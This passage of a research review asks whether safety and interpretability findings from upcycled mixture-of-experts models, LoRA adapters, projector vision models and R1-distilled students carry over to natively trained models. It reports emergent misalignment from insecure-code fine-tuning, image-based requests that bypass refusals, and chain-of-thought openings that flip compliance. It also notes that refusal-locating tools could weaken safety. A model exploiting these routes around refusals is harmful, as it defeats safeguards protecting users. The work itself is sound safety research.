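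The benchmark scores call for more caution. The upcycled models had inherited the dense model's training on a trillion tokens, so the native model had seen a third as much text in total. Specialisation may partly explain why partial re-initialisation beat plain copying. However, adding noise to the copies gave a score of 39.1, and completely re-initialising the experts while keeping the dense model's attention and embeddings gave 38.9. Quite varied ways of making the copies differ therefore improved on plain copying.

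### Similar weights as a sign of common origin

In *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models*, Lo, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared the experts within three early open models. They flattened each weight matrix into a vector and computed the cosine similarity between experts in the same layer. In Mixtral 8x7B, whose origins were unclear, most similarities fell between 0.2 and 0.4, with an average of about 0.3. In DeepSeekMoE and Grok-1, both trained from scratch, they were close to zero.

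Mixtral's developer had not said how it trained the model. Lo and colleagues conjectured that it had upcycled Mixtral from its dense model Mistral 7B, partly because each Mixtral expert had a similarity of about 0.6 to Mistral's feed-forward network. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose each expert equals a common ancestor m plus its own change dᵢ, and that the changes are equally large and at right angles to m and to each other. Then

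cos(Eᵢ, m) = ‖m‖ / √(‖m‖² + ‖d‖²) and cos(Eᵢ, Eⱼ) = ‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + ‖d‖²),

so the similarity between two experts is the square of their similarity to the ancestor. The square of 0.6 is 0.36, which is within the range that Lo and colleagues observed.

The order of the hidden units is stronger evidence. Shuffling the units of a network doesn't change what it computes, so matching units in two separately initialised experts would be in the same positions only by chance. Lo and colleagues searched for the ordering that made pairs of experts most similar. In Mixtral, the best ordering was close to the existing one (a rank correlation of 0.75) and barely raised the similarity. In the other two models, the correlation was about zero, and the similarity stayed around 0.01 after reordering.

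Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, found another resemblance between Mixtral and Mistral. They estimated how much each layer's feed-forward step raised the probability of correct factual answers. The increase peaked sharply at layer 28 in both models, and the totals were almost the same, at 6.79 and 6.74. Together, these findings make it very likely that Mixtral was upcycled, but this remains an inference. Lo and colleagues also cite observations from the training of Skywork-MoE that upcycled experts stayed more similar to each other than randomly initialised ones did.

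Weight similarity indicates where experts came from much more reliably than what they do. Grok-1's experts have nearly unrelated weights, but they produced very similar outputs on a short test sentence. Lo and colleagues suggest that each expert is large enough to learn much the same general knowledge. Inferring specialisation from low weight similarity would therefore be a mistake for at least this native model.

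Comparing features instead of weights brings other difficulties. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained a small dense model and a small mixture of experts separately from scratch. They then fitted a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that describes the activations of two models with one set of features. It found 18,940 shared features, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 910 specific to the mixture. The settings that suit comparisons of a model with its fine-tuned version penalise shared features much less than model-specific ones. These settings worked badly here, and Chaudhari and colleagues had to make the two penalties more nearly equal. Even then, some features counted as shared pointed in opposite directions in the two models. An upcycled model should be easier to compare with its dense source, since the two start with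 the same internal coordinates.

### What experts do

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, asked whether neurons inside experts are easier to interpret than those in dense models. Neurons are harder to interpret when they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The researchers trained probes for 58 concepts, such as verbs or function definitions in code, and let each probe read only a few neurons. If a probe can detect a concept from one neuron, that neuron is probably fairly dedicated to the concept.

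In the six mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron often gave nearly the best possible result, while dense models usually needed more than one. The most informative comparison was between OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, and the dense OLMo-7B. OLMoE's neurons were less polysemantic, even though OLMo-7B uses seven times as many parameters per token. Both models were trained natively, so this comparison is evidence about the architecture but not about upcycling.

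Herbst and colleagues also found cleaner neurons in sparser models, those that use a smaller share of their experts for each token. Mixtral uses a quarter of its experts and scored worst among the mixture-of-experts models, though still better than dense models. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses a sixteenth and did much better. Part of this trend may come from the method, which reports the best probe from any expert in any layer. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts and Mixtral has 256, so the search in Qwen3-30B-A3B has many more chances to find a good probe.

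They next used a language model to label whole experts in OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Most experts specialised in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX or completing chemical suffixes. To check the labels, the researchers wrote new prompts for 30 OLMoE experts. On prompts that fitted its label, an expert usually ranked among the top eight contributors to the expected word. On prompts written for other experts, the router did not select it in 80% of cases.

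*Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (Do, Le and Tran, 2026) reached a different conclusion. The study searched ten models for experts that were active on mathematics questions, especially on the most influential words in those questions. Tripling the router's weight for the top expert improved mathematics scores in every model, by 3% to 45%. The models included OLMoE and DeepSeekMoE, which are native, and Qwen1.5-MoE, which its developer has described as upcycled from a smaller dense Qwen model.

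The two results are compatible if an expert can help with mathematics by doing one narrow task that often comes up in it. The gains are fairly weak evidence that an expert specialises in mathematics. Do and colleagues used only a tenth of the benchmark's mathematics questions, so the smallest gains could be due to chance. Raising an expert's weight could also help for reasons unrelated to its speciality.

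Li and colleagues studied how shared and routed experts contribute to factual recall in models that have both. Qwen1.5-MoE normally ranked the right answer in its top ten for 85% of questions. It did so for 3% with only its shared experts active, for none with only its top routed expert, and for 82% with the shared experts and one routed expert. This fits the researchers' idea that shared experts do general processing and routed experts refine the result.

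They also blocked the ten routed experts that contained the most neurons important for each type of question. The table shows the effect on the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

| Question | Qwen1.5-MoE (upcycled, shared experts) | OLMoE (native, none shared) |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace suggested by a name | 0.85 → 0.81 | 0.82 → 0.60 |
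| Capital of a country | 0.71 → 0.40 | 1.00 → 0.76 |
| Language of a country | 0.94 → 0.92 | 0.96 → 0.68 |
| Colour inside a fruit | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.76 → 0.41 |
| Category of an object | 0.83 → 0.79 | 0.80 → 0.66 |

OLMoE lost more than Qwen1.5-MoE on every question type except capitals. The paper's abstract reports a 76% drop for OLMoE, which seems to be a mistake for the fall to 0.76. Li and colleagues attribute Qwen1.5-MoE's robustness to its shared experts and greater depth. Upcycling could equally explain it, by leaving the model with more redundant experts, and this comparison cannot separate the three explanations.

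### Origin or design

The models in these studies differ in several ways at once. The last four models in this table were probably not upcycled, but the studies do not establish this.

| Model | Origin | Routed experts used per token | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | Probably upcycled | 2 of 8 | No |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Upcycled | 4 of 60 | Yes |
| Marco-Mini | Upcycled | 8 of 256 | No |
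| Grok-1 | Native | 2 of 8 | No |
| DeepSeekMoE | Native | 6 of 64 | Yes |
| OLMoE | Native | 8 of 64 | No |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Presumably native | 8 of 128 | No |
| gpt-oss-20b | Presumably native | 4 of 32 | No |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | Presumably native | About 1 in 11 | Yes |
| Qwen3-Next | Presumably native | A small share | Yes |

Only the similarity of expert weights clearly depends on whether a model was upcycled or trained natively. Reliance on shared experts depends on the model's architecture. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Ying, Lin and colleagues (2025) ranked experts by how often they contributed strongly to answers on MMLU. Shared experts filled all of the top ten places in every model they examined that had them. In gpt-oss-20b, which has none, many experts contributed, but each did so rarely. Some of this difference is inevitable, because a shared expert runs on every token and a routed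 one does not. The difference still makes an upcycled model with shared experts a poor proxy for a native model without them.

The link between sparsity and clean neurons is harder to judge, because Mixtral is both the least sparse mixture-of-experts model that Herbst and colleagues tested and the only one that was probably upcycled. Its experts might be harder to interpret because each handles a quarter of the tokens on average, or because they still share much of Mistral's general-purpose network. Two other models could help separate these explanations. Grok-1 is as sparse as Mixtral but was trained natively, while Marco-Mini was upcycled but is even sparser than Qwen3-30B-A3B. If sparsity explains the difference, Marco-Mini's neurons should be clean and Grok-1's should resemble Mixtral's.

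I expect sparsity to explain most of it, partly because Marco-Mini's recipe includes slicing, partial re-initialisation and several trillion tokens of further training. Jiang and colleagues report that related languages share patterns of expert use in their upcycled models, while isolated languages have more specialised patterns. So at least some upcycled models develop structured routing.

The number of experts per token also affects how much one expert can do alone. Li and colleagues found that Mixtral ranked the right answer in its top ten for 86% of questions with one expert per token, compared with 90% with the usual two. OLMoE did so for less than 20% with one expert, compared with 83% with the usual eight. Mixtral's smaller drop may be because each of its experts began as a complete feed-forward network. But one expert is also half of Mixtral's usual number and only an eighth of OLMoE's.

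### Refusal in particular experts

If a few experts handle refusal, developers could monitor them, protect them during later fine-tuning, or strengthen refusal through the router. The method Do and colleagues used for mathematics could in principle raise the weights of experts that are active when a model refuses. Refusal may be localised enough for this, since *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* found that steering one well-chosen expert gave most of the effect of steering the whole layer.

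Herbst and colleagues warn that tools for locating behaviour in experts could also help someone weaken safety behaviour. They recommend treating experts' labels as tentative, testing them by removing experts and trying unfamiliar inputs, and not relying on interpretability alone to guarantee safety. A developer could also weaken safety behaviour by accident. Deleting rarely used experts to save memory may remove some that matter for refusal, because ordinary text contains few harmful requests.

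An expert may also depend heavily on other parts of the model. When Li and colleagues suppressed one attention head in Qwen1.5-MoE, the average router weight of the top four experts fell by 54% and the ranking score for factual answers fell by 29%. When they forced one important expert to stay active, the score recovered to 85% of its original value. If refusal works similarly, monitoring only the experts would miss a failure in the attention heads that lead the router to select them.

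An upcycled model brings a further problem. Suppose an auditor blocks expert i, and the router picks expert j in its place with about the same weight g. The layer's output changes by

g (Eⱼ(x) − Eᵢ(x)).

Blocking an expert has no measured effect if its replacement is a copy, even when refusal depends on the function they share. The test measures how much an expert differs from its replacement, which depends only partly on how important the expert's function is. In a briefly trained upcycled model, blocking experts one at a time might well leave refusal intact, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that native models are equally robust.

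The timing of safety training matters too. If developers upcycle a model that already refuses harmful requests, every copy inherits whatever the dense feed-forward network contributed to refusal. With Shan and colleagues' recipe, that contribution would start almost entirely in the shared expert. If developers upcycle a base model and then train it to refuse, the experts that receive harmful requests will get most of the relevant gradient. Safety training after upcycling is closer to what happens in a native model, so the resulting model should be a better proxy.

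Developers could also use upcycling to add a safety expert. They would copy a dense model's feed-forward network, train the copy to handle harmful requests, and train a router to choose between the copy and the original. Such a model might be useful, and an auditor would know where to look for the safety behaviour. But because the developers would have chosen that location, finding the behaviour there would be no evidence of where ordinary training puts it.

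Nakamura and colleagues tested a related design for ordinary abilities. They trained separate copies of a dense model on Japanese, English and code, then combined the feed-forward networks of these copies and the original into one mixture of experts. This model scored 38.6, below the partly re-initialised model's 40.3, despite using 300 billion more tokens. Experts trained for a domain in advance were apparently not the most useful ones for the mixture. The same might be true of a safety expert. If so, the router could send more tokens to other experts as training continued.

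Expert indices are arbitrary, even between two native models, so the index of the expert that handles refusal in an upcycled model can't be used to predict anything about a native one. The degree to which refusal is concentrated in a few experts might carry over, provided that the upcycled model has the same sparsity and shared experts as the native one, started from well-differentiated copies, and learned to refuse after a long period of further training. This is an extrapolation from results on routing and factual recall.

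Nakamura and colleagues have released their checkpoints, so a fairly direct test is possible. A team could train the native, plainly upcycled and partly re-initialised models on the same refusal data, then block experts in each, starting with those that affect refusal most, and count how many it takes to halve the refusal rate. If specialisation in the partly re-initialised model is as close to native as its routing suggests, the counts for those two models should be similar, and the count for the plainly upcycled model should be much higher.

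## Adapters: low-rank updates and attached vision encoders

The native counterpart of a low-rank adapter (LoRA) is training that updates every weight, which is how developers usually post-train their own models. The counterpart of a projector, which lets a language model take in images, is a model that learned from images and text together from the start.

### What a low-rank update changes

If a frozen weight matrix W₀ has m rows and n columns, LoRA's correction turns it into

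W = W₀ + (α/r) B A,

where B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, and α sets the strength of the correction. The rank r limits how many independent directions the correction can act in. B starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like its source.

Full fine-tuning trains all mn numbers in an m by n matrix, while LoRA at rank r trains r(m + n). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning trains about 16.8 million numbers, and LoRA at rank 16 trains about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. At rank 2,048 both methods train the same number, but LoRA's correction can still act in only half of the possible directions.

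The two methods often reach similar scores on the task they train for. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, asked whether they also change the weights in similar ways. They used the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

W = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ.

Each piece responds to one input direction vᵢ and writes to one output direction uᵢ, with strength σᵢ, the singular value. The researchers decomposed each matrix before and after fine-tuning. They then computed the cosine similarity between each of the tuned matrix's ten strongest output directions and every output direction of the original. They call a tuned direction an intruder dimension if its highest similarity is below a chosen threshold.

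An intruder is still a mixture of the original directions, but it combines so many of them that it resembles none. An equal mixture of 4,096 original directions, for example, would have a similarity of only 1/64 with each.

In LLaMA2-7B, LoRA produced intruder dimensions at ranks up to 256, while full fine-tuning almost never did. An adapter of rank 2,048 trained on mathematics had none and looked much like full fine-tuning. But even adapters of very high rank had intruder dimensions when the researchers fixed α at 8 instead of letting it grow with the rank.

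Intruders seem to contribute more to side effects than to the trained skill. In one adapter trained on mathematics, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size. This reduced forgetting, measured as the rise in loss on pretraining text, by a third and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. LoRA still usually causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning, though it caused more at high learning rates and when the researchers trained a model on six tasks in sequence.

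### When intruders appear

Later work has confirmed the basic finding. *VeFA* (2025) reports intruder dimensions in RoBERTa-L, a small language model, on every language-understanding task it examines. *The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) covers many more models and finds that how often intruders appear depends heavily on the source model. With rank-256 adapters, they appeared in 91% of the matrices in Mistral-7B, 45% in the recurrent model Mamba, 8% to 17% in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and none in OLMo-2.

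They explain these differences with a threshold θ that they calculate from the singular values of W₀ alone. If σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of BA, an intruder should appear once the trained correction is multiplied by

s* = θ / ((α/r) σ₁(BA)).

A value below 1 predicts that the adapter already has an intruder as trained. The prediction was within a factor of two for 82% of matrices. Giving every matrix in an adapter the same median value does equally well, but that median can only be computed after measuring the intruders. The threshold also separated matrices with intruders from those without fairly well (average AUROC 0.89), and it worked about as well on six adapters that other people had trained.

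Full fine-tuning stayed far below the threshold. In Qwen2.5-7B, its update spread over roughly 385 directions, and the strongest new one reached only 0.5% of the threshold. Spreading, the explanation Xie and Alanwar give, can account for only part of this shortfall. Dividing an update evenly among 385 directions makes it about 20 times weaker in each than if it were all in one direction, but the strongest new direction fell short of the threshold by a factor of about 200. The full update must also have been smaller, or have lain mostly along directions that were already strong in W₀.

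Lowering the learning rate may make an adapter resemble full fine-tuning more closely, without the need for a higher rank. When Xie and Alanwar halved the learning rate for Mistral, the share of matrices with intruders fell from 91% to 27%, and the model did no worse on the mathematics it was learning.

### Which findings this threatens

Claims about weights are directly at risk of not transferring. An auditing tool that looks for hidden changes among a matrix's strongest singular directions might do very well on a Mistral adapter and find nothing after full fine-tuning on the same data. Merging the adapter into the model would not remove this difference, because intruder dimensions are a property of the merged matrix. Researchers often plant test behaviours with adapters, so a tool tested only on those models could look better than it is.

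Claims about behaviour are at risk only if the two methods generalise differently from the same data, as they do with forgetting. A more important case for safety is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of harmful answer starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same data with rank-32 LoRA and with full fine-tuning. One dataset contained 6,000 coding answers with undisclosed security flaws, and another contained openly harmful medical advice. They then asked the trained models eight open-ended questions unrelated to code and used a judge model to count the answers that were both coherent and misaligned.

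| Training data | LoRA, base model | LoRA, instruct model | Full, base model | Full, instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code (four seeds) | 1.84% | 3.41% | 0.06% | 0.34% |
| Harmful medical advice (one seed) | 28.5% | 25.1% | 21.3% | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice (one seed) | 0.38% | 0.25% | 0.88% | 1.00% |

An adapter would have been a good proxy for full fine-tuning on the medical data but a misleading one on the insecure code. The main runs used different learning rates for the two methods, but the gap on insecure code remained when both used the same learning rate and training script (3.50% with LoRA against 0.12% with full fine-tuning, for the instruct model). The gap was not completely reliable, since one of five LoRA seeds showed almost no effect in the instruct model.

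Fully fine-tuned models also tended to answer in code, which could hide misalignment that would show up in prose. A related coding model answered certain prompts in prose about 90% of the time, yet at most 1.8% of its coherent prose answers to them were misaligned.

Raising the rank brought the adapter closer to full fine-tuning. The rate fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. But the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 stayed at or below about 2% at every rank, so tests on only these smaller models would have missed the difference between ranks.

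Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank (LoRA) update has too little capacity to learn insecure coding separately, so it strengthens a "misaligned persona" that the model already has. They suggest that full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the narrow skill without the persona. To test this, they computed a direction for the persona from the difference between activations on misaligned and aligned answers. In the instruct model, LoRA's weight changes were 3.7 times as concentrated on this direction as chance would predict, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning.

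The concentration did not appear for a second, independently built persona direction, even though adding that direction to the model's activations also caused misaligned answers. I therefore put more weight on the behavioural difference than on this explanation of it. A team that can't afford full fine-tuning could at least train adapters of several ranks. If a side effect shrinks as the rank rises, it may not appear after full fine-tuning.

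### Attached and built-in vision

In a projector model such as LLaVA, an image encoder divides a picture into patches and turns them into vectors z₁, …, zₖ. The projector P, often a very small network, converts each of these to the same width as the language model's token vectors. The language model then receives

P(z₁), …, P(zₖ), followed by the text tokens,

and processes them all in the same way. The encoder has usually learned to match pictures with captions, so its vectors already carry a good deal of meaning. Some early-fusion models, which see images from the start of training, also learn to generate them.

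*The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu et al., 2024) found that visual information reaches the text by different routes in natively trained and retrofitted models. The study compared Chameleon and Emu3, which were trained from scratch on images and text, with four models built on existing language models. In each model, a special token marks the end of the image. The researchers stopped the text from attending either to this token or to the image tokens before it, and measured the quality of the resulting captions.

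| Model | Normal caption score | Marker blocked | Image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B (native) | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3 (native) | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA (attached vision) | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

Replacing the marker's state with one from a picture of another animal made the new animal the more likely answer in about 90% of cases for Chameleon and 75% for Emu3, but had no measurable effect in LLaVA. A safety probe on the marker would therefore be well placed in Chameleon but nearly useless in LLaVA. Emu3 also gets image information by other routes, since its score on a question-answering benchmark fell more when the experimenters blocked the image tokens than when they blocked the marker.

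These models differ in more than origin. Chameleon and Emu3 also generate images, and their encoders capture low-level visual detail instead of meaning. Two of the attached models, Janus and VILA-U, generate images too but behave like LLaVA, so image generation doesn't produce the bottleneck by itself. However, their encoders supply features already matched to text, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the encoder from that of training history. Serra and colleagues also removed most of the dependence on the marker by hiding it during fine-tuning, which shows that a native model can work without it.

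### When vision enters pretraining

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) directly varies when images are introduced in training. In its main experiment, each model trained on a trillion tokens, with text alone for the first 0 to 800 billion and an even mix of text and images for the rest. Most visual scores fell steadily as the text-only phase grew longer. But the model with the longest text-only phase also saw only a fifth as many image tokens as the model trained on the mix from the start, so this experiment doesn't separate the effect of introducing images later from the effect of using fewer of them.

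A larger comparison avoids this problem. Its two mixture-of-experts models each had 13.5 billion parameters and were trained on 2 trillion tokens with the same amount of visual data, but one was given images throughout training and the other only in the last 40%. The early model averaged 41.4 on visual understanding, against 40.7 for the late one, and scored 52.9 against 51.8 on language benchmarks. The late model was slightly better at reading text and charts in images (26.2 against 25.2). Each model was trained only once, so differences this small could partly be chance.

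The timing had clearer effects inside the models. In a separate experiment, five models started from language checkpoints trained on between 0 and 800 billion tokens, and each then trained on another 200 billion tokens of text and images. The more text a model had trained on first, the weaker the activations in its image-processing feed-forward layers and the less it attended to image tokens. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* calls this "vision laziness". Those feed-forward layers started from random weights in every run, so earlier training of the layers themselves can't explain the difference.

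Claims about how much a model relies on its images therefore seem less likely to transfer from late to early fusion than overall benchmark scores. However, the experiments measure capability and do not test refusal.

### Robustness on a graded scale

*FusionAudit* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts 18 open models by how deeply they combine vision and language. In level 1 models, a projector connects an image encoder to a language model. Level 2 models have had large-scale joint training, but visual information still enters only at the input. In level 3 models, visual information enters at several layers, or images and text share layers from the beginning. A theoretical level 4, which no model in the audit reaches, would have no separate image encoder.

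The audit tested whether altered images made the models answer questions about charts, documents and pictures incorrectly. It counted only questions that a model had answered correctly with the original image.

| Average result | Level 1 (4 models) | Level 2 (7 models) | Level 3 (7 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with original images | 34.5% | 68.4% | 77.7% |
| Failures, standard tests | 86.4% | 71.5% | 50.5% |
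| Failures, stronger tests added | 97.0% | 88.4% | 75.6% |
| Could read misleading text in the image when asked | 38.9% | 68.6% | 81.0% |
| Gave the misleading text as the answer | 22.4% | 15.9% | 11.6% |

Models with deeper fusion tend to be more robust here, but Zhang and colleagues warn that fusion level varies together with model family, scale and training data, and they describe the trend as only correlational. Their results for individual models support that caution. Six of the seven level 3 models belong to the Qwen family. Among the larger Qwen models, the failure rate fell from 79.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B (level 2) to 73.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B (level 3) and 59.5% for Qwen3.5-9B (also level 3), so most of the improvement came between two models at the same level. In the Gemma family, the level 3 model Gemma4-E4B had a slightly higher failure rate (88.7%) than Gemma3-4B (85.4%), a level 2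 model of similar size.

The levels also don't reliably show when a model first learned from images. Qwen3-VL is at level 3 because visual information enters at many layers, but *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* lists it among late-fusion models. To find out whether late attachment causes a weakness, a researcher needs the model's training history as well as its level.

The researchers took some of the questions that models had got wrong because of altered images, and restored the activations from the original image up to a chosen layer. In level 1 models, restoring up to some layer brought back the right answer in 92% of these cases, compared with 63% at level 2 and 26% at level 3. Within the Qwen family, the rate also fell, from 70% to 21%. This method of locating failures would therefore be much less useful in models with deeper fusion than in projector models.

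### Refusing the same request in text and images

Projector models often refuse a harmful request in plain text but answer it when an image conveys part of the request. *MMALIGNER* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap with 972 harmful requests, each in a text-only version and a version with an image. The last column gives the refusal rate with images divided by the rate for text.

| Model | Refused, text only | Refused, with image | Share kept |
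|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.6% | 0.6% | 1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.4% | 4.0% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.0% | 49.8% | 61% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 76.2% | 49.3% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.0% | 57.0% | 69% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.0% | 46.9% | 68% |

A failure to understand the images is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap. Two judge models agreed that at least 97% of the harmful pairs expressed the same intent. When the four open models did not refuse, an average of 92% of their answers at least partly addressed the harmful request.

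Late attachment doesn't seem to be necessary for the drop in refusals with images either. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* lists Gemini among early-fusion models, and Gemini-3-Flash still refused 22 percentage points less often with images. Llama 3.2 Vision, which belongs to a family on the late-fusion list, kept almost as large a share of its refusals as Gemini-3-Flash did. The two LLaVA models differ most from the others in the table, but safety training could easily explain this, since LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT were already weak at refusing text requests.

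Late attachment could still make the gap larger. To test this fairly, researchers could give the early and late 13.5-billion-parameter models the same text-only refusal training, then compare how often they refuse requests with images. Until someone runs such a test, a gap in a projector model is a good reason to look for one in a native model, but it doesn't reliably show how large that gap would be.

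The evidence about the mechanism is better for models with attached vision encoders. *MMALIGNER* computed a refusal direction from text prompts alone and added it to the activations of the four open models while they processed harmless requests with images. This made them refuse 68% to 92% of the requests. Adding an equally large vector in the opposite direction produced refusals in at most 8% of cases, and adding one at right angles produced them in at most 18%.

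The text-trained refusal mechanism therefore still works when an image is present, but harmful requests with images often fail to activate it strongly enough. In Qwen2.5-VL, 92% of harmful text requests passed the estimated threshold at which the model starts to refuse, compared with 43% of those with images. The direction carries over from text to images, but the researchers had to estimate the threshold separately for each. After they trained the models to move harmful requests with images past the threshold, the average refusal rate with images rose to 99%, and general performance fell by less than 2%.

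It is unclear whether a text-derived direction would work as well in a native model. Serra and colleagues found that image and text states are almost at right angles throughout Chameleon, with a median cosine similarity below 0.10, while in LLaVA it rises to about 0.5 in the later layers. This separation could keep harmful content in an image from reaching a refusal mechanism learned from text. But it may matter less for the refusal direction, which comes from the last token of the prompt, and that token is normally text even when the request includes an image. Repeating the intervention on Chameleon would test this directly, if the version used refuses enough text requests to give a reliable direction.

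## Distilled models as stand-ins for their teachers

An adapted model keeps its source's weights, but a distilled student may share none with its teacher, in which case anything they have in common must have come through the teacher's outputs. Much of the research on how reasoning models work still uses distilled students of DeepSeek-R1 instead of R1. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. R1 learned to do this largely through reinforcement learning, while its students learned by imitation.

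### Three kinds of distillation

The simplest kind is to fine-tune the student on text that the teacher has written. For a prompt x and a teacher's response y, the loss is

−Σ log p(yₗ | x, y₁, …, yₗ₋₁), summed over positions l,

where p is the student's probability.

Distillation on output probabilities usually uses the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence as its loss, Σ q(v) log(q(v)/p(v)), where q(v) and p(v) are the teacher's and student's probabilities for token v at a given position.

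In on-policy distillation, which Raje and colleagues used to convert attention, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. The loss is often the reverse divergence, Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)), where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the student and teacher give to token v. It is large when the student gives a high probability to a token that the teacher makes very unlikely. If the teacher gives 99% to a refusal and 1% to a harmful continuation, while the student gives 50% to each, the forward divergence is 0.64 and the reverse divergence is 1.61, so the reverse version penalises the student's harmful option more heavily.

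Whether the teacher or the student writes the training text probably matters more for safety than which loss formula is used. A teacher that always refuses never starts a harmful answer, so a student trained only on its text gets no practice at recovering after starting one.

None of these methods guarantees that the student will work like the teacher. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) tested how similar distillation on probabilities makes a student to its teacher, using over 4,000 small image, audio and text models trained for the study. One control replaced the teacher's probabilities with a uniform distribution, which contains no information about the teacher. Distilled students were often only marginally more similar to the teacher than control students, and the uniform targets often gave the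 largest gains in accuracy.

Where students clearly resembled the teacher, their agreement with it had increased more on its mistakes than on its correct answers. Some of this difference is expected, because a control trained on the right labels already agrees with the teacher wherever the teacher is right. The text models were also tiny, so the results are only weak evidence about large language models.

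### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developer's report, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describe four stages of training after pretraining:

1. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of conversational reasoning.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with rule-based rewards for correct answers, format and consistent language.
3. Fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, which combined the best outputs of the model from stage 2 with data on other tasks.
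4. Reinforcement learning on a wider range of prompts, with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness as well as reasoning.

DeepSeek trained the students much more simply than R1. It fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples from R1 and applied no reinforcement learning. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, point out that R1's last training stage used a safety reward model trained on 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe, while no safety training is documented for the students.

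The 800,000 samples used to train the students are probably the same set used in stage 3 of R1's training, since the sizes match. If so, the samples predate R1's safety stage, and the students were not trained on outputs of the finished model. Any refusal behaviour they have would then come from their source models or from refusals in the samples.

The students are popular in large part because they are convenient. R1's 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, and recording activations requires additional memory. An 8-billion-parameter student takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each and fits on a single graphics card. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) chose three of the students because they are moderate in size and researchers can read their chains of thought, which developers of closed models often hide.

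### Where reasoning models refuse

An ordinary chat model has to start refusing or complying with its first words, but a reasoning model could decide whether to refuse before, during or after its chain of thought. To find out when reasoning models decide, Yamaguchi and colleagues gave about 2,400 harmful or borderline prompts to two models distilled from R1, to Qwen3-8B (distilled from a larger Qwen3 model) and to GPT-OSS-20B. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning and taught it to reason about safety policies in its chain of thought.

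For each prompt, five chains of thought were generated, then five answers from each chain. A judge model scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (detailed compliance). If a model settled on refusal before reasoning, its answers would be no more consistent within a single chain of thought than across different chains.

| Model | Average compliance | Spread of scores, same prompt | Spread, same prompt and same reasoning |
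|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Holding the reasoning fixed reduced the average standard deviation in all four models, so the chain of thought affects refusal in both distilled and reinforcement-trained models.

R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B seem to differ in when the outcome becomes fixed. For each model, Yamaguchi and colleagues took 32 prompts where the outcome depended almost entirely on the chain of thought. They kept the first sentence, then the first two, and so on, and regenerated the rest ten times at each point. The outcome was often fixed after a single sentence in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but became fixed gradually in GPT-OSS-20B.

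Small differences in the wording of the opening changed whether the distilled model complied. For a request about identity theft, the average compliance score was 0.98 when the opening had the model "trying to figure out" how someone might commit it, and 0.00 when the opening noted that someone was asking how to do it. The same two openings gave 1.00 and 0.13 in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has a different source model but the same teacher. Both students may therefore have learned from R1's text which kinds of opening go with which kinds of answer.

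Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that a student trained to imitate reasoning may learn the form of deliberation without its full function, and warn that findings from distilled models may not transfer. This is plausible, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distillation. GPT-OSS-20B is also larger, has a different architecture and was explicitly trained to reason about safety, which could by itself spread the decision over many sentences. Testing R1 with the same openings would be more informative. If R1's refusals also depend on the first sentence, the students have inherited the pattern and would be better proxies for R1 on this point than the contrast with GPT-OSS-20B suggests.

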